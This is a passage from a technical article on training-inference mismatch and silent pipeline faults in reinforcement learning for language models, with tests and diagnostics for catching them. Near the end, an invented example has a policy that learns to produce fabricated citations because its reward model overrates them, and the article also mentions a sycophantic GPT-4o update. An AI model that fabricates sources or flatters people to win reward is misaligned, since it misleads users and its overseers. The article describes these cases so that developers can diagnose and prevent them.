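The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that uses each batch for one update and has no clipping, which could hide the effect. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a competition math benchmark, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without mixture-of-experts layers was also unstable with vLLM and much steadier with VeXact.

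The researchers then trained the smaller model with GRPO, whose importance ratio needs the old policy's probability. They tried both common ways to get it with vLLM:

| Setup | Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Both programs agree | Stayed near 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputed | The trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 |
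| vLLM, passed on | The sampling engine | Fell to about 0.4 |

Recomputing the samples' probabilities in the trainer hides the mismatch with the sampling engine. Before the first update, the trainer divides each probability by itself, so every ratio is 1 and the samples look as if they came from the trainer's policy. In the recomputed run, estimates of the KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The researchers found a systematic error in the loss that was larger for tokens in answers with below-average rewards.

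Using the engine's probabilities corrects the denominator, but the trainer still computes gradients for its own version of the policy. An update that improves this version may not improve the one vLLM runs. In a separate test on grade-school math, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction after an update, such as falling when the advantage was positive, compared with none when using VeXact.

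Of the corrections tested, TIS combined with rejecting whole responses came closest to VeXact. The rejection rule adds up a measure of mismatch over all the tokens in a response and drops the response if the total exceeds a threshold. Basing the rule on the mismatch alone worked better than basing it on the full ratio, which also reflects intended changes to the policy. The combination wastes some rollouts, though, and it may remove long responses most often because the total tends to grow with length. Developers also need a run without mismatch to tell whether they have set the thresholds well.

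This is the best evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse. The GRPO result held across three random seeds, on another dataset and with a small Llama model. But all the training was on mathematics, and the researchers tested the corrections only on small models, so the best combination may differ for large models or agents.

### Precision or optimization

Researchers disagree about why such small errors become so damaging. Qi, Liu and colleagues blame BF16 in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025). FP16, an older format, also has 16 bits but uses three more of them for precision, so neighboring numbers are eight times closer together. In the earlier addition example, both orders give the same total in FP16. Qi and colleagues found that switching both programs to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable across several RL algorithms, model families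 and training libraries. FP16 barely changed the accuracy of a trained model, so the benefit came from better training. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* also reports greater stability and much smaller gradients with FP16.

FP16 requires little new code, but its largest value is about 65,000, compared with about 3 × 10^38 for BF16. Very small gradients can also round to zero in FP16, so the program has to multiply the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number. If FP16 makes correction unnecessary, it can save computation by removing the extra pass that computes π_old. Qi and colleagues estimate that this pass takes about a quarter of the trainer's work.

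Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that precision is not the root of the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 math problems, and accuracy collapsed around step 300 as the mismatch grew. Most forms of importance sampling only delayed the collapse, but token-level TIS prevented it. Training also collapsed in FP16. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, which suggests that the mismatch is not just a fixed amount of rounding noise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects.

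Their argument for a lower learning rate starts from a standard bound on the expected improvement from one update:

η(1 − Lη/2) · ‖g‖² + η(1 − Lη) · ⟨g, b⟩ − (Lη²/2) · (V + ‖b‖²)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the true gradient, b is the bias in its estimate, V is the variance and L bounds the curvature. When η is small, halving it roughly halves the first two terms but cuts the last to a quarter. A lower learning rate therefore reduces the effect of noise faster than it slows progress. It doesn't give the same advantage against a bias that points against the true gradient, because the middle term, which contains that bias, shrinks only as fast as progress does.

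A low learning rate from the start would waste time, so Zhang and colleagues lower it during the run. They base the schedule on a surge early in training, when the average response grows from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more. They halve the rate at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, but 250 only delayed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best.

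The schedule needs almost no extra computation, and it improved accuracy further when combined with TIS. But the factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family trained on the same data, and a run without such a surge would give no signal for setting the interval.

In the zero-mismatch experiment, removing the mismatch prevented collapse without any change to the learning rate, so mismatch was a cause of those failures and not just a symptom. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the learning rate affects how large the mismatch becomes. Both findings can be true if rounding errors cause the mismatch and large updates amplify it. Neither paper tests the learning-rate schedule in a pipeline without mismatch, which would show whether the schedule does anything besides limit the mismatch.

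The case for FP16 as a complete solution is weaker. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 improved the uncorrected averages by at most 0.3 points. Lower precision can also work if the sampling engine and the trainer use it in the same way. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that the mismatch between 8-bit sampling and BF16 training was larger in larger mixture-of-experts models, and that using 8-bit numbers in both programs removed the part of the mismatch caused by the number format. *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), also from LMSYS, reports reward curves close to those of BF16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B in both 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

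The sampling engine and the trainer can still produce different probabilities when both use the same number of bits. Anyscale switched on 8-bit calculation separately in each, and the two scaled numbers differently. A 4-billion-parameter model became unstable within 70 steps. The average importance ratio π/μ stayed near 0.75. It should be 1, because averaging π/μ over the engine's samples adds up all of the trainer's probabilities. An uncapped average of 0.75 suggests that about a quarter of the trainer's probability was on tokens that the engine almost never produced.

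### Replaying the choice of experts

Ma and colleagues remove the routing differences directly with a method called rollout routing replay. The sampling engine records which experts processed each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates each expert's weight, so the router can continue to learn. In the test on 2,048 math problems, the method halved the KL divergence between the two programs to 0.00075, close to the value for the model without experts. Tokens with large probability gaps became about a tenth as common.

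In one RL experiment, ordinary GRPO crashed at step 120. Replay prevented collapse, slowed training by only 3.45%, and gave better results than TIS. The comparison used each run's best checkpoint, so it measures peak accuracy, not stability.

Replay requires the engine to store which experts it used for every token at every layer and pass this record to the trainer. When an agent works over several turns, the engine must also save the record with its cached calculations. Replay is harder to use if the weights change in the middle of a response. It doesn't remove ordinary rounding differences, and it doesn't help with models that have no experts.

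### Making both programs agree exactly

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a pipeline in which vLLM and the training program TorchTitan give identical results. The developers checked every kernel used to compute probabilities, gave the trainer vLLM's versions and wrote the matching gradient calculations. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school math for 100 steps, the KL divergence between the programs was exactly zero. The model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels.

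The run was 2.4 times slower, and the developers had to maintain two copies of the model's code. Any small difference between the copies would bring the mismatch back. The two programs also took turns on a single machine, which is uncommon in large runs. If they agreed exactly when given the same weights, any difference left in asynchronous training would come from sampling with older weights.

For now, a zero-mismatch pipeline is most useful as a reference. A developer can run it briefly on a small model to see whether a faster pipeline learns the same way. For long runs, capped token-level correction is a reasonable starting point, with routing replay added for mixture-of-experts models.

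### Effects on the model's behavior

Exact agreement removes the mismatch between the sampling engine and the trainer, and FP16 reduces it, but importance sampling only corrects for it during training. Qi and colleagues point out that this correction improves the policy as the trainer computes it, while users receive answers from a sampling engine. The same weights may therefore behave slightly differently in use. This difference could also affect safety tests, so developers should run them with the engine, precision and settings they will use after release.

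The studies so far have measured stability and accuracy through rewards, gradients and scores, mostly in mathematics, with some tests of coding and general knowledge. None tested whether mismatch makes a model less honest or more willing to help with harmful requests. Mismatch also differs from a faulty reward, because rounding errors do not favor any particular kind of answer the way OpenAI's reward favored goblins.

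Mismatch could still affect behavior indirectly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found a larger error in the loss for answers with below-average rewards. If the same happened in safety training, where harmful answers receive low rewards, it could change how strongly the model learns to avoid them. Researchers could test this by running the same safety training with and without mismatch and comparing how often the two models refuse harmful requests.

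## Tests that catch handoff failures

Most handoffs have an expected result, so developers can test them directly instead of waiting for a problem to appear in the training curves. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests at Amazon, which runs them on newly released models before its teams start training. In September and October 2026, the researchers checked five models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Tests that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. Complete training runs, which were judged by whether they followed their recipe and stayed stable, were the first to find only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were present in runs that passed.

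These tests covered supervised training. RL adds a reward, a reference policy and a sampling engine, so an RL run needs further checks:

| Check | What to compare | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs, before training | Every program's IDs and loss masks for the same conversations | Identical | Different templates, tokenizers or settings |
| Weights, after loading | Loss on a fixed text before saving and after loading | Equal within rounding | Missing, rearranged or wrong weights |
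| Reward path, before RL | Known good and bad answers, followed through to the optimizer | Recorded scores, with good answers above bad ones | Wrong sign, scale, text or parser |
| Probabilities, at step 0 | Policy with reference, and trainer with sampling engine | KL of 0 and ratios of 1, within numerical error | Wrong reference, or programs that calculate differently |
| Weight transfer, after the first update | The engine's log-probabilities before and after, and the trainer's | Changed, and close to the trainer's new values | Failed, partial or corrupted transfer |
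| Fresh outputs, during training | Reward and independent judgments | Both improve | A reward that no longer tracks quality |

### Token IDs and weights

The fixed conversations should include cases where programs tend to differ, such as a missing system message, several turns, a tool call, earlier reasoning, and a message that ends in a space. The SFT code, reward model, sampling engine, trainer and evaluation program each encode these conversations, and a script compares the token IDs one by one. A reward model from another family has its own tokenizer, so its IDs should instead match those from its own training.

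The position of the first difference often points to the cause. A difference at the start suggests a missing or doubled beginning-of-sequence token, one at a role marker suggests a template mismatch, and one inside a word suggests re-encoding. For rollouts, the script should compare the token IDs the engine sampled with those that reached the trainer.

Different programs can produce the same wrong output, so Wen and colleagues used the model's official template and tokenizer as the reference. The comparison needs no GPU. Wrong tokens and loss masks accounted for 12 of the 61 problems, and 11 of those were silent. In one case, a faulty mask excluded GLM-5.3-Flash's end-of-turn token, so training never taught the model when to stop.

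A checkpoint can also load incorrectly without raising an error. One framework transposed some weight matrices in gpt-oss-20b, but their shapes still matched because they were square. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 200,000 tokens would have a lower loss, 12.2. The training loss then fell, and the run passed the stability test.

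If this happened in RL, the policy and the reference could load the same damaged weights and agree perfectly at step 0. Comparing the loss on a fixed text with a previously recorded value would expose the damage. Wen and colleagues also fill every weight with an invalid value before loading, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to find. To test exporting, they train for one step with a learning rate of zero and confirm that the exported weights match the original bit for bit.

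### The reward path

Developers can test the reward path by feeding it a few dozen stored prompts with answers of known quality in place of the sampling engine's output. The set should include an empty answer, an answer with no end token, a correct answer in an unusual format, and an answer that mentions the right number in its reasoning but ends with a wrong one.

The raw scores should equal the ones developers recorded when they accepted the reward model. If every score differs by the same factor or the same amount, the normalization has probably changed. Irregular differences suggest a wrong checkpoint, a wrong template or a score read at the wrong token.

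The test has to include an optimizer update, because in OpenAI's 2019 accident the reward model's scores were correct and the sign changed afterwards. With one good answer that earns 1 and one bad answer that earns 0, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, so a small update should raise the good answer's average log-probability per token relative to the bad one's. At step 0 the policy equals the reference, so the true gradient of the KL penalty is zero and the reward alone determines the direction of the update. This test would have caught OpenAI's reversed reward before the run started.

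### Probabilities at step 0

At step 0, the KL divergence from the reference and the difference between the trainer's old and current log-probabilities should both be zero. Even a small deviation can indicate a real problem, though it is easy to dismiss as rounding. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose importance ratios moved away from 1 when NVIDIA split it across four GPUs. The trainer was using different batch sizes to compute the old and current probabilities. When NVIDIA made the batch sizes equal, the ratios returned to 1 and the accuracy problem disappeared.

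Developers can use measurements to set a limit for numerical error. Wen and colleagues ran the same training step twice, and ran the reference code in both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. They allowed a gradient error of up to four times the larger of the two differences. Steps with no known fault had errors of up to 3.44 times that difference, and steps that failed because of a known fault had errors of at least 4.35 times, so the limit narrowly separated the two groups.

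The sampling engine's probabilities need a separate comparison. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* uses the average

error = (1/n) · Σ exp(|log p_trainer − log p_engine|)

over n sampled tokens. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and NVIDIA investigates anything above 1.05 when both programs use the same precision. The average can hide large errors. It equals 1.05 if every token is off by 5%, but also if one token in 20 is off by a factor of two, so developers should record the largest gaps too. NVIDIA accepts occasional spikes but not a rising trend. Abnormal values did not always affect the reward or validation accuracy in its experiments, so normal curves are weak evidence that the programs agree.

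The test can also miss errors where the engine wrongly gives a token almost no probability, because that token hardly ever appears in the engine's samples. NVIDIA suggests a stricter test that repeats the measurement on text sampled from the trainer, although in practice it uses only the engine's samples.

### The first weight update

After the first update, the engine and the trainer should both score a fixed token sequence. The engine's log-probabilities should differ from its old ones and match the trainer's new ones. Checking only for a difference is not enough, because corrupted weights can also change the log-probabilities. *LoongSage* (2026), a report on a framework for training agents, describes a transfer that finished without an error but corrupted a tensor that had the same shape in both programs but a different layout in memory.

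Comparing generated text is too crude a test of whether an engine received new weights, because one update changes a model very little. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (Zhang, 2026) compared weights after 14 optimizer updates in a system that samples and trains with 8-bit numbers. Only 5.8% of the 16-bit weights in the comparison had changed, and 0.84% of the 8-bit values derived from them. An engine could therefore generate exactly the same answer before and after a successful transfer.

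If the engine's log-probabilities do not change, the problem may be in the trainer. Wen and colleagues found a run that kept its weights in BF16 and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Because of rounding, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values, but the loss looked normal.

Partial transfers are harder to detect. Zhang met seven failures while connecting the two programs. Five were silent, meaning the transfer reported success and every tensor had the right shape. Sampling engines often make rearranged copies of the weights when they load a model, and in one silent failure the transfer updated the weights but not the copies for the model's experts. The KL divergence between the engine and the trainer was 0.047, not far above the main experiments' maximum of 0.037. Another failure left some layers in the wrong precision and produced a KL of 0.007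 to 0.010, which is normal for 8-bit systems, so no alarm based on KL could have caught it.

Zhang caught the outdated copies by running one expert on random input inside the engine and comparing the result with a plain calculation from the new weights. The relative error was 1.74, compared with about 0.05 in a healthy model. To find the layers in the wrong precision, Zhang had to query the engine for the weights it held in 8 bits, because a check based on the configuration file missed the fault. All these runs used a single random seed and lasted at most 60 steps, but that matters little for faults present from the first transfer.

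A check can also fail silently. One of Zhang's monitors ran but printed nothing because another library had switched off the monitor's messages. Wen and colleagues report an unfinished check as inconclusive, never as a pass. When a check's tolerance could hide a fault, they insert that fault into a copy of the data and confirm that the check detects it.

### Independent judgments of fresh outputs

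The earlier checks test whether the programs work together, but a reward model can become unreliable without any program failing. People or a separate grader should therefore regularly judge the current policy's outputs without seeing the reward. A useful measure is how often they prefer the current policy's answer to the starting model's.

Chance typically shifts a win rate near 50% by about 8 percentage points with 36 comparisons, but by only about 2 with 500. Verma saw a ranking based on 36 samples change when the test grew to 500, and now requires at least 500 samples before accepting a checkpoint.

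The judge should also make different mistakes from the reward model. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, many reward models, especially those that output only a score, become less accurate when question difficulty or reasoning format changes. Reward models trained on the same data may share errors, as in an ensemble. People and reliable verifiers are better judges, even if they can cover only a small sample.

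### A practitioner's catalog of faults

*What Broke & Why* lists dozens of faults with their symptoms and fixes. Several would escape the usual charts but not the checks above:

| Fault | What the run shows | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The engine does not get new weights after waking from a memory-saving sleep mode | The reward never moves | The engine's log-probabilities after an update |
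| The reward function returns nothing, which the trainer counts as 0 | Some answers score as if they were wrong | Replaying known correct answers |
| The loss includes padding when a response never ends | No error, but biased statistics | Loss masks for an unfinished response |
| Training and evaluation use different templates | Format errors appear only in evaluation | Token IDs |
| A program loads an old copy of the weights from another folder | Normal training of the wrong model | Loss on a fixed text |
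| The engine turns off randomness when asked for one answer at a time | The policy stops exploring | Sampling the same prompt twice |

The empty reward is dangerous because 0 is also the normal score for a wrong answer. If the grading program crashes on a correct answer, the optimizer learns to avoid that answer. Verma recommends that development runs stop whenever a reward is not a number. In Verma's experience, the missing weight transfer and the padding error waste the most time because neither produces an error message to search for.

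The catalog is one person's record of faults on small machines. It shows that these faults happen but not how often, and large clusters will have others. For many of the framework faults, Verma gives a public bug report number, so developers can check whether their version is affected.

### From symptom to cause

Once a check fails, developers still have to find the cause. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed and two similar frameworks. Crashes and wrong results were among the most common symptoms, and nearly every type of cause could produce either. The fixes changed ten or fewer lines of code in 48% of cases.

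Training curves reveal obvious faults much more reliably than subtle ones. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) introduced 16 types of fault into 768 RL runs on arithmetic problems and added 11 normal runs. They then trained a program to identify the fault from curves such as reward, KL and entropy. Its macro-F1, a score that accounts for missed cases and false alarms and weights every fault type equally, was 85.5% for obvious faults but 42.2% for subtle ones. They kept only faulty runs whose curves showed the expected signs, so the test excluded completely silent faults. Those are probably harder to identify than even the lower figure suggests.

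Looking inside the model gives better evidence. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected 90 silent errors from public bug reports, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was lower accuracy in answers that otherwise looked normal. Other errors produced gibberish, different results for the same input, or broken tool calls. The causes were spread widely:

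| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The engine's general code, such as scheduling | 30.6% |
| The code or settings for a particular model, including chat templates | 25.5% |
| GPU kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

In one case, vLLM limited attention to nearby text in every layer of Gemma 3, when only some layers should have had that limit. Accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking for the cause. An RL run that used vLLM to generate answers would have trained the model on these degraded answers.

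Gu and colleagues built Ekka, a system in which an AI agent compares a faulty engine with a reference version of the same model. The agent matches up the parts of the two programs, which often have different names and structures, and writes code to align their intermediate results. For each part, Ekka then calculates

R = ‖X_engine − Y‖ / ‖X_ref − Y‖

where Y is the reference's result in full precision, X_ref is its result in low precision, and X_engine is the engine's result. A ratio near 1 means that the engine's error is no larger than ordinary rounding error. Ekka looks for the first part where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high, because later parts inherit the error. In correct engines, 99% of ratios were below about 1.4, while the faulty parts that the researchers measured had ratios between 3 and 1,094.

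On a benchmark of 17 errors, Ekka identified the faulty part in 80% of single attempts and found 88% of the errors within five attempts, naming up to three candidates per attempt. A diagnosis with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $30 on average, which is cheap compared with months of developers' time. But the benchmark covers only errors in model code and kernels that the researchers could reproduce, so the 80% does not apply to all 90 errors. Ekka is less suited to scheduling faults, which may not leave a consistent difference to trace.

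Ekka also diagnosed four unsolved errors, and developers confirmed all four. One was a missing beginning-of-sequence token that lowered Gemma 3's score on grade-school math. Comparing token IDs would have revealed the missing token without an agent.

### What independent duplication catches and misses

Ekka depends on a second program that does the same job, as do some of Wen and colleagues' tests, such as the comparison of gradients from a single training step. Independent programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, so a disagreement can expose an error even if both run normally. Limozin and colleagues consider the DeepSpeed fault hard to detect without comparing frameworks. Developers had compared the engine with another framework in about half of the resolved cases that Gu and colleagues studied.

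Duplication doesn't catch errors that both versions share. The Ariane 5's backup unit, for example, was identical to the main one and had the same error. Wen and colleagues cite research in which comparing results from CPUs and GPUs missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. In their own tests, 27 of the 61 problems came from underlying libraries, which different frameworks may share. Two frameworks can also make the same mistake without sharing code. When exporting Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, two frameworks left out the same lookup table. Comparing the two exports would not have revealed the omission, but comparing either one with the original release would have.

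A new model may have no second implementation to check against. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face version when Wen and colleagues tested it, so they gave no verdict on its layers. They instead compared each setting with the framework's standard recipe, but only for reference, because both run the same new code and would share any mistake in it.

### What a run record must hold

A run record should identify the starting checkpoint, tokenizer, chat template, reward model or verifier, and reference policy. File names are not enough, because a folder can contain an outdated copy. Verma records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for the tokenizer and the template. The template's hash should be computed from the formatted text, because a changed default can alter that text without changing the template file. Verma also records software versions, random seeds, the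 evaluation script, and the methods for averaging the loss and for estimating and applying the KL penalty.

Some of these items change during a run, such as when developers retrain the reward model or reset the reference. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different causes can produce similar changes in reward or entropy, and recommends storing measurements with the model versions and settings that produced them. If reward jumps at the same step that developers switch to a new reward model, the switch may explain the jump.

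The record should also cover restarts. Wen and colleagues found five silent faults in resuming from a saved checkpoint. After one restart, GLM-5.3-Flash's optimizer had lost its step count, and the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, compared with at most 0.02% between repeated uninterrupted runs.

Matching hashes prove that two stages used the same file, but not that the file was correct. They mainly help narrow the search after a failure, which works best if developers follow Verma's advice to change one thing per run.

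### Diagnosing an invented run

In this invented example, a company trains an assistant by RL with a learned reward model. The reward rises steadily for 300 steps. Judges prefer the assistant's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time at step 100, but only 43% at step 300.

The team considers four explanations. The reward model may overrate the policy's new outputs. The release version, which produces the answers for the judges, may use a different chat template from training. The reference may be an older checkpoint than the team intended. The sampling engine and the trainer may disagree about probabilities. If only one of these is true, the checks should give different results:

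| Check | Shifted reward model | Wrong template | Stale reference | Sampler mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs in training and release | Match | Differ | Match | Match |
| KL from the reference at step 0 | Zero | Zero | Above zero | Zero |
| Error between engine and trainer | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Above 1.05 |
| Quality with the training template | Still low | Recovers | Still low | Still low |
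| Reward model's agreement with judges on new outputs | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady |

The team begins with the quick checks. The token IDs match, and the judges still prefer the SFT model when the new policy runs with the training template. The average error between the engine and the trainer has stayed near 1.02. Zhang's experience shows that such averages can miss a fault, so the team also tests individual layers inside the engine, and they pass.

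KL started at zero in the log, and the reward model's scores have risen, so a stale reference probably doesn't explain the rising reward chart. It could if the chart showed the reward after subtracting the KL penalty and the reference were an early SFT checkpoint. The penalty would then start high and shrink as the policy moved back toward that checkpoint, so the charted reward would rise even if the reward model's scores did not.

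The stored good and bad answers still receive their recorded scores, so the reward path works. Judges then label 500 new pairs, each with one answer from the SFT model and one from step 300. The reward model agrees with the judges on 48% of these pairs, compared with 74% when both answers came from the SFT model. Many of the answers it overrates contain citations, most of which are invented.

To test this explanation, the team deletes the invented citations from 50 answers and scores them again. The average score falls by about one point, although the judges prefer the edited answers. This is stronger evidence than the drop in agreement, because the edit changes only the suspected cause. The team then returns to the checkpoint from step 100 and retrains the reward model with the new comparisons added.

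Verma describes a similar pattern, "reference drift", in which reward and KL rise while quality falls, usually between steps 100 and 300. One suggested fix is a stronger KL penalty, which would have slowed the damage in this example, but the reward model would still have favored invented citations.

### The wrong objective, passed on correctly

Interface tests cannot show that the objective is right. Suppose a company's labeling instructions favor confident answers even when the evidence is weak. The labelers follow the instructions, the reward model learns their preferences, and the optimizer receives the correct scores with the correct sign. A test that checks whether stored good answers score above bad ones also passes, because the same instructions defined which answers were good. The policy becomes overconfident even though every handoff works as specified.

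Independent judges also miss the problem if they follow those instructions. They need a different standard, such as whether the confident claims are true. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a partial example, since the company reported no error in how the thumbs-up signal reached the optimizer, and its A/B tests measured the same kind of approval.
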